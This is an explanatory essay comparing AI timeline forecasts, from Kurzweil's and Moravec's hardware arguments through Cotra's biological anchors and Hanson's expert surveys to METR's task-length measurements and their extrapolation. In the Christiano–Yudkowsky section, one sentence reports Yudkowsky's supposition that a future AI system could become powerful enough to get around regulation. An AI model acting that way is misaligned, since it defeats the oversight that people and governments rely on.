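Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* are unusually easy to check because many are for specific years. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, judged 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Kurzweil had earlier scored his own predictions at 102 out of 108.

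The disagreement is partly about what counts as a single prediction. Kurzweil's book forecasts intelligent roads for long-distance travel and adds that local roads will remain conventional. Armstrong's list counts these as two predictions, so Kurzweil loses a point for the ambitious one and gains a point for the trivial one. Predictions that depend on Moore's law, such as those about laptops, supercomputers and software, also tend to succeed or fail together. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score.

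Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, since many of the predictions were quite specific. That is probably true, but random guessing is easy to beat. A better test would compare the predictions with what other well-informed people expected in 1999, which the exercise did not do.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers assessing 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, with 10 per cent undecided. The assessors agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they judged false. Most of these were about virtual reality, including a prediction that artificial touch would be fully convincing and that people would often prefer it to meeting in person.

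A commenter on the 2009 scoring noted that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done better on software. Speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks all arrived close to 2019, and few people in 1999 would have predicted them from the translation and speech programs of the day. This is some evidence for his AI forecasts, though it doesn't test the 2029 date.

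### Whether enough hardware brings the ability

A computer as fast as the brain would still need a program that can think. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, believed in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked major theoretical breakthroughs.

Moravec attributed AI's slow progress between 1960 and 1990 to a lack of computing power. Computing power in general grew a hundred-thousandfold over that period, but the machines available to individual AI programs stayed near 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) because funding shrank and was split among more groups. After 1990 those machines doubled in power every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive long distances. The timing fits his view, but this is one episode, and researchers were also moving from hand-written rules to programs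 that learn, which may explain some of the progress.

In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange of comments on the paper, Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progresses. If it was the typical researcher's, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would speed up AI. It might instead be the largest computer available to anyone. The two readings give dates about twenty years apart. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2005, when nobody knew what program would make it think.

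Chess later showed how much the required hardware depends on the program. In 2009 a chess program running on a mobile phone won a tournament with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Better software had cut the computation needed for top-level chess by a factor of about ten thousand, equivalent to 13 doublings of hardware. A hardware threshold estimated from the brain or from current programs can therefore be far too high.

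Kurzweil's critics thought his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain was far too low, or that hardware was irrelevant. Modis, who thinks anything subject to competition follows an S-curve, argued in "The Singularity Myth" (2006) that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Modis thought the world was near the steepest part of the curve, so change would soon slow down. Kurzweil already accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves, so he and Modis disagreed about whether new technologies would keep replacing old ones.

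Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific objection in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011). They argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how human thought works, and that this understanding doesn't grow exponentially because each step in understanding a complex natural system requires more specialised knowledge than the last. They called this the complexity brake. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

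Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than its wiring, because the genome is too small to specify each connection. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes of compressed design information, roughly half of it relevant to the brain. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. He also cited a benchmark planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

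AI developers did not need to understand the brain, though both sides had assumed that they would. Kurzweil had expected engineers to copy the brain's methods from detailed scans. Instead, researchers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and found that performance improved predictably with scaling, which means increasing the computation, the data and the size of the network. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but it did not stop machines from learning skills that nobody could write down as rules.

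Scaling supports a weaker version of Moravec's claim. Cheap computing let researchers try methods that would have been hopeless on earlier machines, but to produce the abilities, they also had to invent suitable networks and collect the data. The amounts of computing were also far larger than those in Moravec's original calculation. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, which would take his $1,000 computer about a century. He had partly anticipated this by imagining factory computers a thousand times as powerful, which would train a program once and copy it into many robots. Such a machine could train GPT-3 in about five weeks.

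### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, changed the threshold from the computation needed to run a mind to that needed to train one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how many calculations it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Calculations | Weight |
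| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ before adjustments | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback over hours or days | In between | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback over weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
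| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that animal brains have computed since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes, Cotra reserved the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

The three neural-network anchors, which carry most of the weight, use one formula:

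training computation = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience. Cotra centred her estimate on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because artificial designs are probably less efficient. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed to learn whether an action worked. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. KP^α is the number of training examples a network with P parameters needs, where K and α come from experiments on smaller networks.

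Cotra's median for the number of examples was about 22 trillion. With a horizon of 30 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰. A horizon of one year multiplies this by about a million. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model could learn to write sensible English from very quick feedback, but learning to run a company or a research programme might require feedback from results that take years to appear.

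To get a date, Cotra estimated when someone could afford the training. Her best guess was that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed over a similar period. Spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. This gave a median date of around 2050. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described affordability as her proxy for the arrival date. She therefore still assumes that people will soon work out how to use the computation once it is affordable.

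Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that the anchors give little information about how people will build AI, and that a new method could make the calculation irrelevant. Scene Wiki's *Bio Anchors* records another complaint, that the report fit "Platt's law", a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set rough bounds on the date. That is a more modest use than predicting a specific year, but many readers remembered only the report's median estimate.

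In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median to 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. She did so mainly because she now thought that a less capable system could be transformative, that training with short horizons might be enough, and that progress had been surprisingly fast. She shortened her forecast even though new research on scaling had shown that large networks need more training examples, and therefore more computation, than she had assumed, so the change came mostly from her judgment about how capable a system must be to be transformative.

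### What the biological anchors got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the model with actual growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. According to the post, Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI's measurements give 10.7 times. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* compares Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model with similar data and finds a wider gap, with growth of 2.5 times a year in the model and about 12 times in the data.

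Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she had said were the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source had found that the computation needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to about two and a half years because she expected slower gains on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark that researchers could aim at directly. Algorithms for leading AI systems have instead improved about threefold a year, which halves the computation needed in under eight months. Astral Codex Ten explains that easy tasks leave less room for improvement than hard ones.

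The choice of anchors, which had been the subject of much of the debate, affects the forecast less than the growth rate does. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, but the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and removing all but the most plausible barely changes the forecast. An error in the growth rate accumulates every year. Covering the twelve orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to a mid-range anchor takes 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, but 12 years at 10.7 times. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised the model for using single values for such rates instead of ranges, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now expect.

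Astral Codex Ten reports that putting the measured rates into Davidson's model moves its date for AGI to about 2030, and treats the match with current expectations as a success for the method. Effective compute has grown, and scaling has continued to succeed without the new paradigm Yudkowsky had thought likely. The match with expectations is much weaker evidence than these observed results, because forecasters' current dates are themselves predictions. Nobody will know whether the thresholds were right until AGI exists.

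### Aschenbrenner's ladder of school ages

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared AI models to children instead of using biological thresholds. He rated OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4, from 2023, at that of a smart high-school student. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute, and estimated that the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four and a half to six of them.

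In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that growth in computing power was adding about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms were adding the equivalent of about another half. Four more years would therefore bring roughly as much growth as the previous four, and he expected a jump in ability as large as the one from a preschooler to a high schooler. He considered it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and wrote that believing this required only believing in straight lines on a graph. Hundreds of millions of such systems could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

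The trend in effective compute has held up well so far. One order of magnitude a year is a factor of ten, close to the 10.7 that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI. But the graph of effective compute doesn't include the school ages, which are Aschenbrenner's impressions of three models. Three models don't show that another equal increase in effective compute would produce a working researcher. Children's abilities also tend to develop together. A student who can pass a calculus exam can usually remember yesterday's conversation and finish a week-long project, whereas GPT-4 did well on exams and poorly on long tasks. Aschenbrenner expected developers to fix such weaknesses by giving models better tools and memory, which he called "unhobbling". His forecast depended on these improvements, but he had no measured rate for them.

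His date is still more than a year away, but events since 2024 have matched fast forecasts better than slow ones. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems could complete tasks that take people hours and were close to completing tasks that take a full day. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 that January. Weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

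Newer models still measure progress in effective compute, but they estimate the threshold from measured performance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

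## Asking experts how much of the way has been covered

Forecasts based on computing power need a threshold, and nobody knows how much computing a human-level machine requires. Robin Hanson, the economist who modelled history as a series of growth modes, instead asked people who had worked in a field for twenty years how much of the way to human level it had covered. They know how far their field has come, and they may have some idea of how far it still has to go.

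### Hanson's question

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he attended a conference on probability methods in the field. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 27 per cent of its sentences true, and 8 per cent as describing something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in twenty years work in his area had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed.

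If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in n years and continues at the same speed, the time left is T = n(1 − f)/f. A field that covered 10 per cent of the distance in twenty years would need another 180 years, and one that covered 5 per cent would need another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

He put the question to other experts he met until 2017, about fifteen people in all. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, lists their answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The table gives some of these answers, with the time left according to the formula.

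| Expert and field | Asked in | Covered in 20 years | Change in speed | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, natural language | 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slower | 180 |
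| Henry Kautz, natural language | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, robotics | 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years | 380 |

The formula magnifies small differences of opinion. An expert who answers 5 per cent instead of 10 adds 200 years to the forecast, and probably no one can judge the distance to human-level ability that precisely.

The distance to human-level ability may also change as a field advances. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each time AI masters a challenge, people discover that human-level ability involves more than they had thought, so more remains to be done than they had expected. Kautz gave a lower figure for language in 2016 than Cardie had in 2013, although language programs had improved in between. This discovery might explain the difference, or the two may simply have disagreed.

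### Constant speed and growing computers

Hanson's division assumes constant speed. Most of the experts he asked before 2014 who commented on speed had noticed no acceleration, which gave him some reason to assume this. But the resources behind AI research were growing, with computing power per dollar rising at least a thousandfold in the twenty years before 2012. If that growth covered 5 per cent of the distance, the other 95 per cent would take nineteen more thousandfold increases, a factor of 10⁵⁷. Even using the 10 per cent answer, the factor would be 10²⁷.

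The largest training runs of 2012 used about 10¹⁸ calculations, so the more optimistic answer implies that human-level AI needs about 10⁴⁵. Cotra's highest anchor, everything that animal brains have computed since neurons evolved, was 10⁴¹. Evolution produced human intelligence with that much, so a requirement ten thousand times larger is hard to believe. Hanson could answer that researchers lacked ideas rather than computing power, but the success of scaling since then counts against that. More likely, equal increases in computing power do not cover equal shares of the distance as experts judge it, and the last shares come much faster than the early ones.

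Language programs have improved faster than Cardie's and Kautz's estimates implied. At Cardie's rate, they would have reached human level in about 2093, and at Kautz's in about 2196. But by 2023, GPT-4 could translate, summarise and answer questions about as well as many educated people. The same kind of model also improved at analogies and at recalling facts, which Hanson's experts had assessed as separate fields. Robots still handle unfamiliar objects much less reliably than people do, so Dollar's low figure for grasping has held up better.

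Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because otherwise experts could define fields in hindsight around whatever had gone well. This was a sensible precaution against overstating past progress, but it couldn't account for a method that would later advance many fields at once.

### The same question in a larger survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 replied. Some of these also answered a version of Hanson's question. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they were asked to consider where their area stood when they started, where it stood now, and where it would need to be for software to match people at the tasks it studied. They then estimated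 what fraction of the whole distance had been covered.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converted 107 of these answers into dates, using each person's years in the field instead of Hanson's twenty years. It assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level.

| Group | Median years left from 2020 | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 years in the field (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |
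| All 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 10 years (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| Hanson's sample | 372 | 2392 |

Experience accounts for much of the gap between the two surveys. Suppose a field covers 3 per cent of the distance in fourteen slow years, then 12 per cent in the next six. Someone who worked in it for all twenty years would calculate that 113 years remain at the average speed, while someone who arrived for the last six would calculate about 42. Which of them is right depends on whether the recent speed lasts or was a temporary burst. Newcomers may also overrate the advances they have worked on. Eight people are too few to decide between these explanations. The surveys also differed in scope, since the 2016 survey covered only machine learning, while Hanson had also asked about areas such as knowledge representation.

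Most of the researchers did think progress had accelerated. Of those asked, 67 per cent said it had been faster in the second half of their career and 10 per cent said the first half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and most again chose the second half. However, researchers would give the same answer if progress were a steady exponential and they judged it by absolute gains. The median respondent had also been in the field for only about five or six years, which is a short time to detect a change of speed.

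AI Impacts had included the fraction question partly because Hanson had found that it gave much later dates than asking people directly, but in this survey it did not. The researchers who were asked directly when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 40 years from 2016, which is also 2056.

The exact match is probably luck, since the direct answers depended heavily on wording. The median rose to 90 years when the survey asked about particular jobs before asking about all occupations. When the survey asked researchers for the probability within 40 years, they gave 30 per cent instead of 50. Since two thirds of respondents thought progress was speeding up, a date calculated by assuming constant speed should have been later than their direct forecasts. Either they expected the acceleration to stop, or they didn't connect the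 two answers.

### Baumann's case against AGI within ten years

Tobias Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines*, from late 2018, applies the argument from slow progress to a much shorter period. It disputes the claim that AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. Baumann reasoned that if AGI were that close, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time. The last result he thought might qualify was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He concluded that progress was too slow for such a short timeline.

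He kept this separate from the possibility that progress would speed up later, since someone could accept that the current rate was too slow and still expect AGI within ten years. He had three reasons to doubt that it would speed up enough:

- AI could not greatly accelerate its own development until it was already highly intelligent, so this feedback would not help it get that far.
- Technologies that attract a lot of money usually improve gradually, as the top speed of cars and the power of computers did. If intelligence is a collection of many skills, AI would have to advance on many fronts, which makes a sudden jump less likely still.
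- Enthusiasm for AI was already high, and more money would not help much if talented researchers were the scarce resource.

Baumann also rejected the argument that people know too little about the future to give AGI less than a 10 per cent chance. Anyone who gave a 10 per cent chance to every dramatic event they knew little about, from nanotechnology to financial collapse, would end up nearly certain that at least one of them would happen within the decade. He put the chance of AGI by late 2028 at no more than 1 to 2 per cent.

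That deadline is still two years away, but the argument from the current rate already looks weak. A commenter replied that, according to OpenAI, the computing power used for leading systems had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012. By that measure, progress in 2018 was extremely fast. Baumann was counting breakthroughs, which are rare and depend on what the observer finds impressive. More funding also led to more progress than he expected, because companies could spend it on larger training runs without finding proportionally more talented researchers.

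Another commenter expected that within a decade AI would do high-school mathematics and write text that readers could not tell from a journalist's. Language models could do both by 2023. A third reader was willing to accept such predictions but thought they left out the hard part, combining separate skills to do a whole job, such as running a company. Success on the narrower tasks doesn't show whether AI can do that.

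### Whether a near goal would look near

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the assumption that AGI would look close if it were close. He wrote that major inventions have often seemed decades away only five years before they arrived, even to leading scientists in the field. One of his examples was Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, though the two of them flew in 1903.

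If experts would call AGI distant whether it was fifty years away or five, their calling it distant is little evidence of when it will arrive. Yudkowsky used this to argue for preparing early. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, quotes him in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) warning that people who wait for certainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

Yudkowsky's examples are all inventions that did arrive. A fair test would include those that seemed decades away and were, such as fusion power. One reader objected that AI had the opposite history, since people had been saying it was ten years away since before the reader was born. So the argument implies that AGI seeming far away is weak evidence that it is, but it gives no reason to think AGI is near, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did.

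Later events give him some support. Grace and colleagues report that researchers' aggregate forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A shift that large in one year means researchers did not know well how far away the goal was. But the shift followed visible advances such as ChatGPT, which suggests that experts do respond to warning signs, though late.

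### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks there will be plenty of warning. He argues that when something is obviously valuable, many people try many approaches to it, so most progress in well-funded fields is gradual. A new method usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. Investors and rivals notice it while it is still catching up, so an observer can track the performance of both methods and estimate roughly when the new one will overtake the old.

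For AI, this means a slightly less capable system should come before an extremely capable one and already have large effects. Christiano turned this into a testable claim that world output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that they have proportionate effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none of them flew under power, even slowly. AlphaGo added only a few new ideas to existing techniques, yet it broke the trend of progress in computer Go. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. He also thought regulation could keep useful systems out of the economy until one was powerful enough to get around it, so he expected economic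 output to grow normally until then.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a civilisation. Abilities that nobody is trying to improve can improve suddenly, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability. Christiano better explains why AI might differ from evolution, but his explanation does not rule out such a change.

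They also disagreed about individual results. In the discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump. As Christiano and Yudkowsky continued their exchange that autumn, Yudkowsky counted one new result as slight evidence for Christiano's view. He also thought that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, would refute Christiano's view of current AI if the report was true. Because they had not agreed on a trend beforehand, each could fit most results into his own account.

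Christiano and Yudkowsky put probabilities on one of their disagreements. In late 2021 Christiano gave about an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence, since both had thought it unlikely.

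The broader record fits Christiano better. In 2021 he described deep learning as still useless for nearly all tasks, but expected it to overtake people and other software fairly soon in many important ones. Language models then improved publicly over several generations as spending rose. In 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that coding systems had advanced faster than it expected over the previous few months, but it described continued rapid growth on METR's measure rather than a sudden break. It also thought the systems' practical usefulness and popularity might have shifted more sharply. Progress can therefore look smooth on a measure even when what people can do with a technology changes fairly suddenly, which is part of Yudkowsky's point.

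None of this tests the most important part of the disagreement, which concerns systems more capable than any that exist. World output is still growing at about 3 per cent a year, as both men would have expected at this stage. If AI systems become able to do most human work and growth stays near that rate, Christiano's position will become much harder to defend. If world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky's position.

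## Extrapolating the length of task that AI can complete

Christiano and Yudkowsky had no agreed measure of AI ability to test their views against. Since March 2025, many forecasters have used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. It measures ability directly, so forecasters don't have to work out how much computing power an ability requires. They still have to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it transforms the world.

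### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks. The original set had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Choosing the shell script from a list of four file names took three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
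2. AI systems attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. Software scores the attempts, and METR counts each as a success or a failure.
3. For each system, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.
4. METR plots the logarithms of these lengths against the systems' release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential, and its slope gives the doubling time.

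The formula for the curve in the third step is:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero, which happens when t equals h. For example, a system with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks. This logistic curve describes one system on tasks of different lengths, so it has no bearing on whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.

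An AI system with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance, on average, of completing tasks that take people two hours. It is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it can do. Its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

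### The original forecast for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues fitted the line to 12 leading models. The first, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and the last, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as their threshold. One reason was the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that a system able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for any task would be better than people at founding companies, writing large programs and making scientific discoveries. Another was that new employees often start to become useful after about a month. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that AI capable of month-long tasks would be transformative, but they did not claim that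 it would be. They also noted that their forecast was for software tasks, whereas Ngo's argument was about tasks of every kind.

Kwa and colleagues put the central date for a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 in their discussion and mid-2028 to mid-2031 in their introduction. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues, they put about half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, but that trend is based on only seven models. None of these ranges allows for a change in the trend or for differences between the test tasks and real work, which they say account for most of the uncertainty.

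In one of their examples, the forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, a month-long horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be delayed by only 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be delayed by 4.8 years.

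### Readings and doubling times since then

The table lists METR's measurements for some of the leading models since GPT-4. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
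| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

Progress has been faster than the original trend. If the time horizon had doubled every 207 days after o3, it would have reached 16 hours at about the end of 2026, but METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March.

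METR and others have given several doubling times, which differ mainly in the period they cover.

| Doubling time | Models included | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 207 days | 2019 to April 2025 | Original 170 |
| 196 days | 2019 to November 2025 | 228, with older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| 131 days | 2023 to November 2025 | 228 |
| 89 days | 2024 to November 2025 | 228 |
| About 3.6 months | Up to GPT-6 Astra | Set of November 2026 |

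The choice of tasks also affects the result, and some of the apparent speed-up comes from the switch to a new set in January. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the new set, it was 131 and 89 days, even though most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better overall, but says its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

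In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent drop is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, it would delay a forecast by less than six weeks. The January doubling times in the table predate the correction.

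Journalists and forecasters often say that the horizon doubles about every four months, which is close to METR's figure of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but that plot showed the horizon doubling every seven months.

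METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks, on which AI systems did less well. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that AI can complete is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

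A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, had also put the pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

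### From 16 hours to a month

Going from 16 hours to a month of work (167 hours) takes about 3.4 doublings (log2(167/16)). Sixteen hours is a lower bound, so the real number of doublings may be smaller. A forecaster could also require 80 per cent success. Mythos Preview's horizon at that level was about 3.1 hours, which is about 5.7 doublings short of a month. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts this horizon at about 4 hours, which would shorten the forecasts by about a third of a doubling time. The table counts from March 2026.

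| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 17 months (August 2027) |
| 4 months | 13.5 months (about May 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
| 207 days | 23 months (February 2028) | 39 months (June 2029) |

The starting value matters almost as much as the doubling time. The interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, reaching a month-long horizon would take 17 months from the bottom of that range and just over six months from the top.

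The newer reading gives a similar date. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, a horizon of a month of work is about two doublings away, which at 3.6 months each means around April 2027. Naam also reports an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models, which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, derived from Anthropic's own index of model ability. Naam thinks such figures greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle in real work.

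Even 80 per cent reliability may be too low for work in which mistakes are expensive. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a model in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by the system's 50% horizon. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth. To complete month-long tasks 99 per cent of the time, a system would need a 50% horizon of 69 months. That is about six doublings beyond a 50% horizon of one month, which would take about two more years at four months per doubling.

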